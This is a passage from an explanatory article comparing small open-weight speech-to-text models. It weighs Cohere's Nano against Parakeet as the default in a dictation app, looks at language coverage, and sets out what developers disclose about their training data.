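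Nano is also the first Cohere model that could compete with Parakeet as a default download. Superwhisper's version of Parakeet is 494 MB, about twice Nano's estimated size at 4 bits. With Nano, a new user with a slow connection could start dictating sooner and would have more memory left for other programs. Nano would also have to match Parakeet's accuracy to be a worthwhile default. Its 4.51% average on FLEURS is not enough to judge this, because it includes five languages that Parakeet v3 does not cover. Superwhisper would need to test both models on the same clips.

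The company's reason in July for keeping Parakeet as the default was language coverage. This is still an obstacle, because Cohere's new models support the same 14 languages as the old one. If Nano were the only default, new users who speak Swedish or Ukrainian would get a model that cannot transcribe their language. To avoid this, Superwhisper could choose which model to download based on the user's keyboard or system language, and Nano would be a reasonable candidate for people with English keyboards.

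Other developers have less reason to switch, because they have no partnership with Cohere to promote. BetterWispr, a free dictation app for Macs, has nine built-in models from the Apple, Parakeet and Whisper families and none from Cohere.

### Open-weight models in December 2026

By December, the companies making open-weight speech models were building both large models for servers and small ones for personal devices. Nemotron, one of the large models, can transcribe a recording, label its speakers, translate it and answer questions about it. Nano belongs to a growing group of small models. In November, Local Model Watch listed Rumble-2-Flash, which has 509 million parameters and supports 45 languages; GigaAM-v4, which has 239 million parameters and can transcribe speech as it arrives; and a version of IBM's Granite Speech 5.0 that runs in a web browser.

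Rumble-2-Flash is almost as small as Nano and covers more than three times as many languages, so size alone does not explain the limit of 14. But accuracy in each language matters more to a user than the number of languages, and a model can support a language and still transcribe it badly.

Developers also differ in how much they disclose about their training data. Alongside Nemotron, Nvidia published Granary v2, a catalogue of 463,062 hours of labelled speech in 48 languages, and the software for processing it. Dotson cautions that this is not the full mixture used to train Nemotron. Coverage is also uneven, with only 8.9 hours of Korean by PyTorchKR's count. But Granary v2 gives outside researchers far more to work with than Cohere's description of the first Transcribe's training data.

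The best commercial services are still slightly more accurate. Local Model Watch describes Transcribe 2 as approaching their accuracy, based on Cohere's own evaluations and the public leaderboards.
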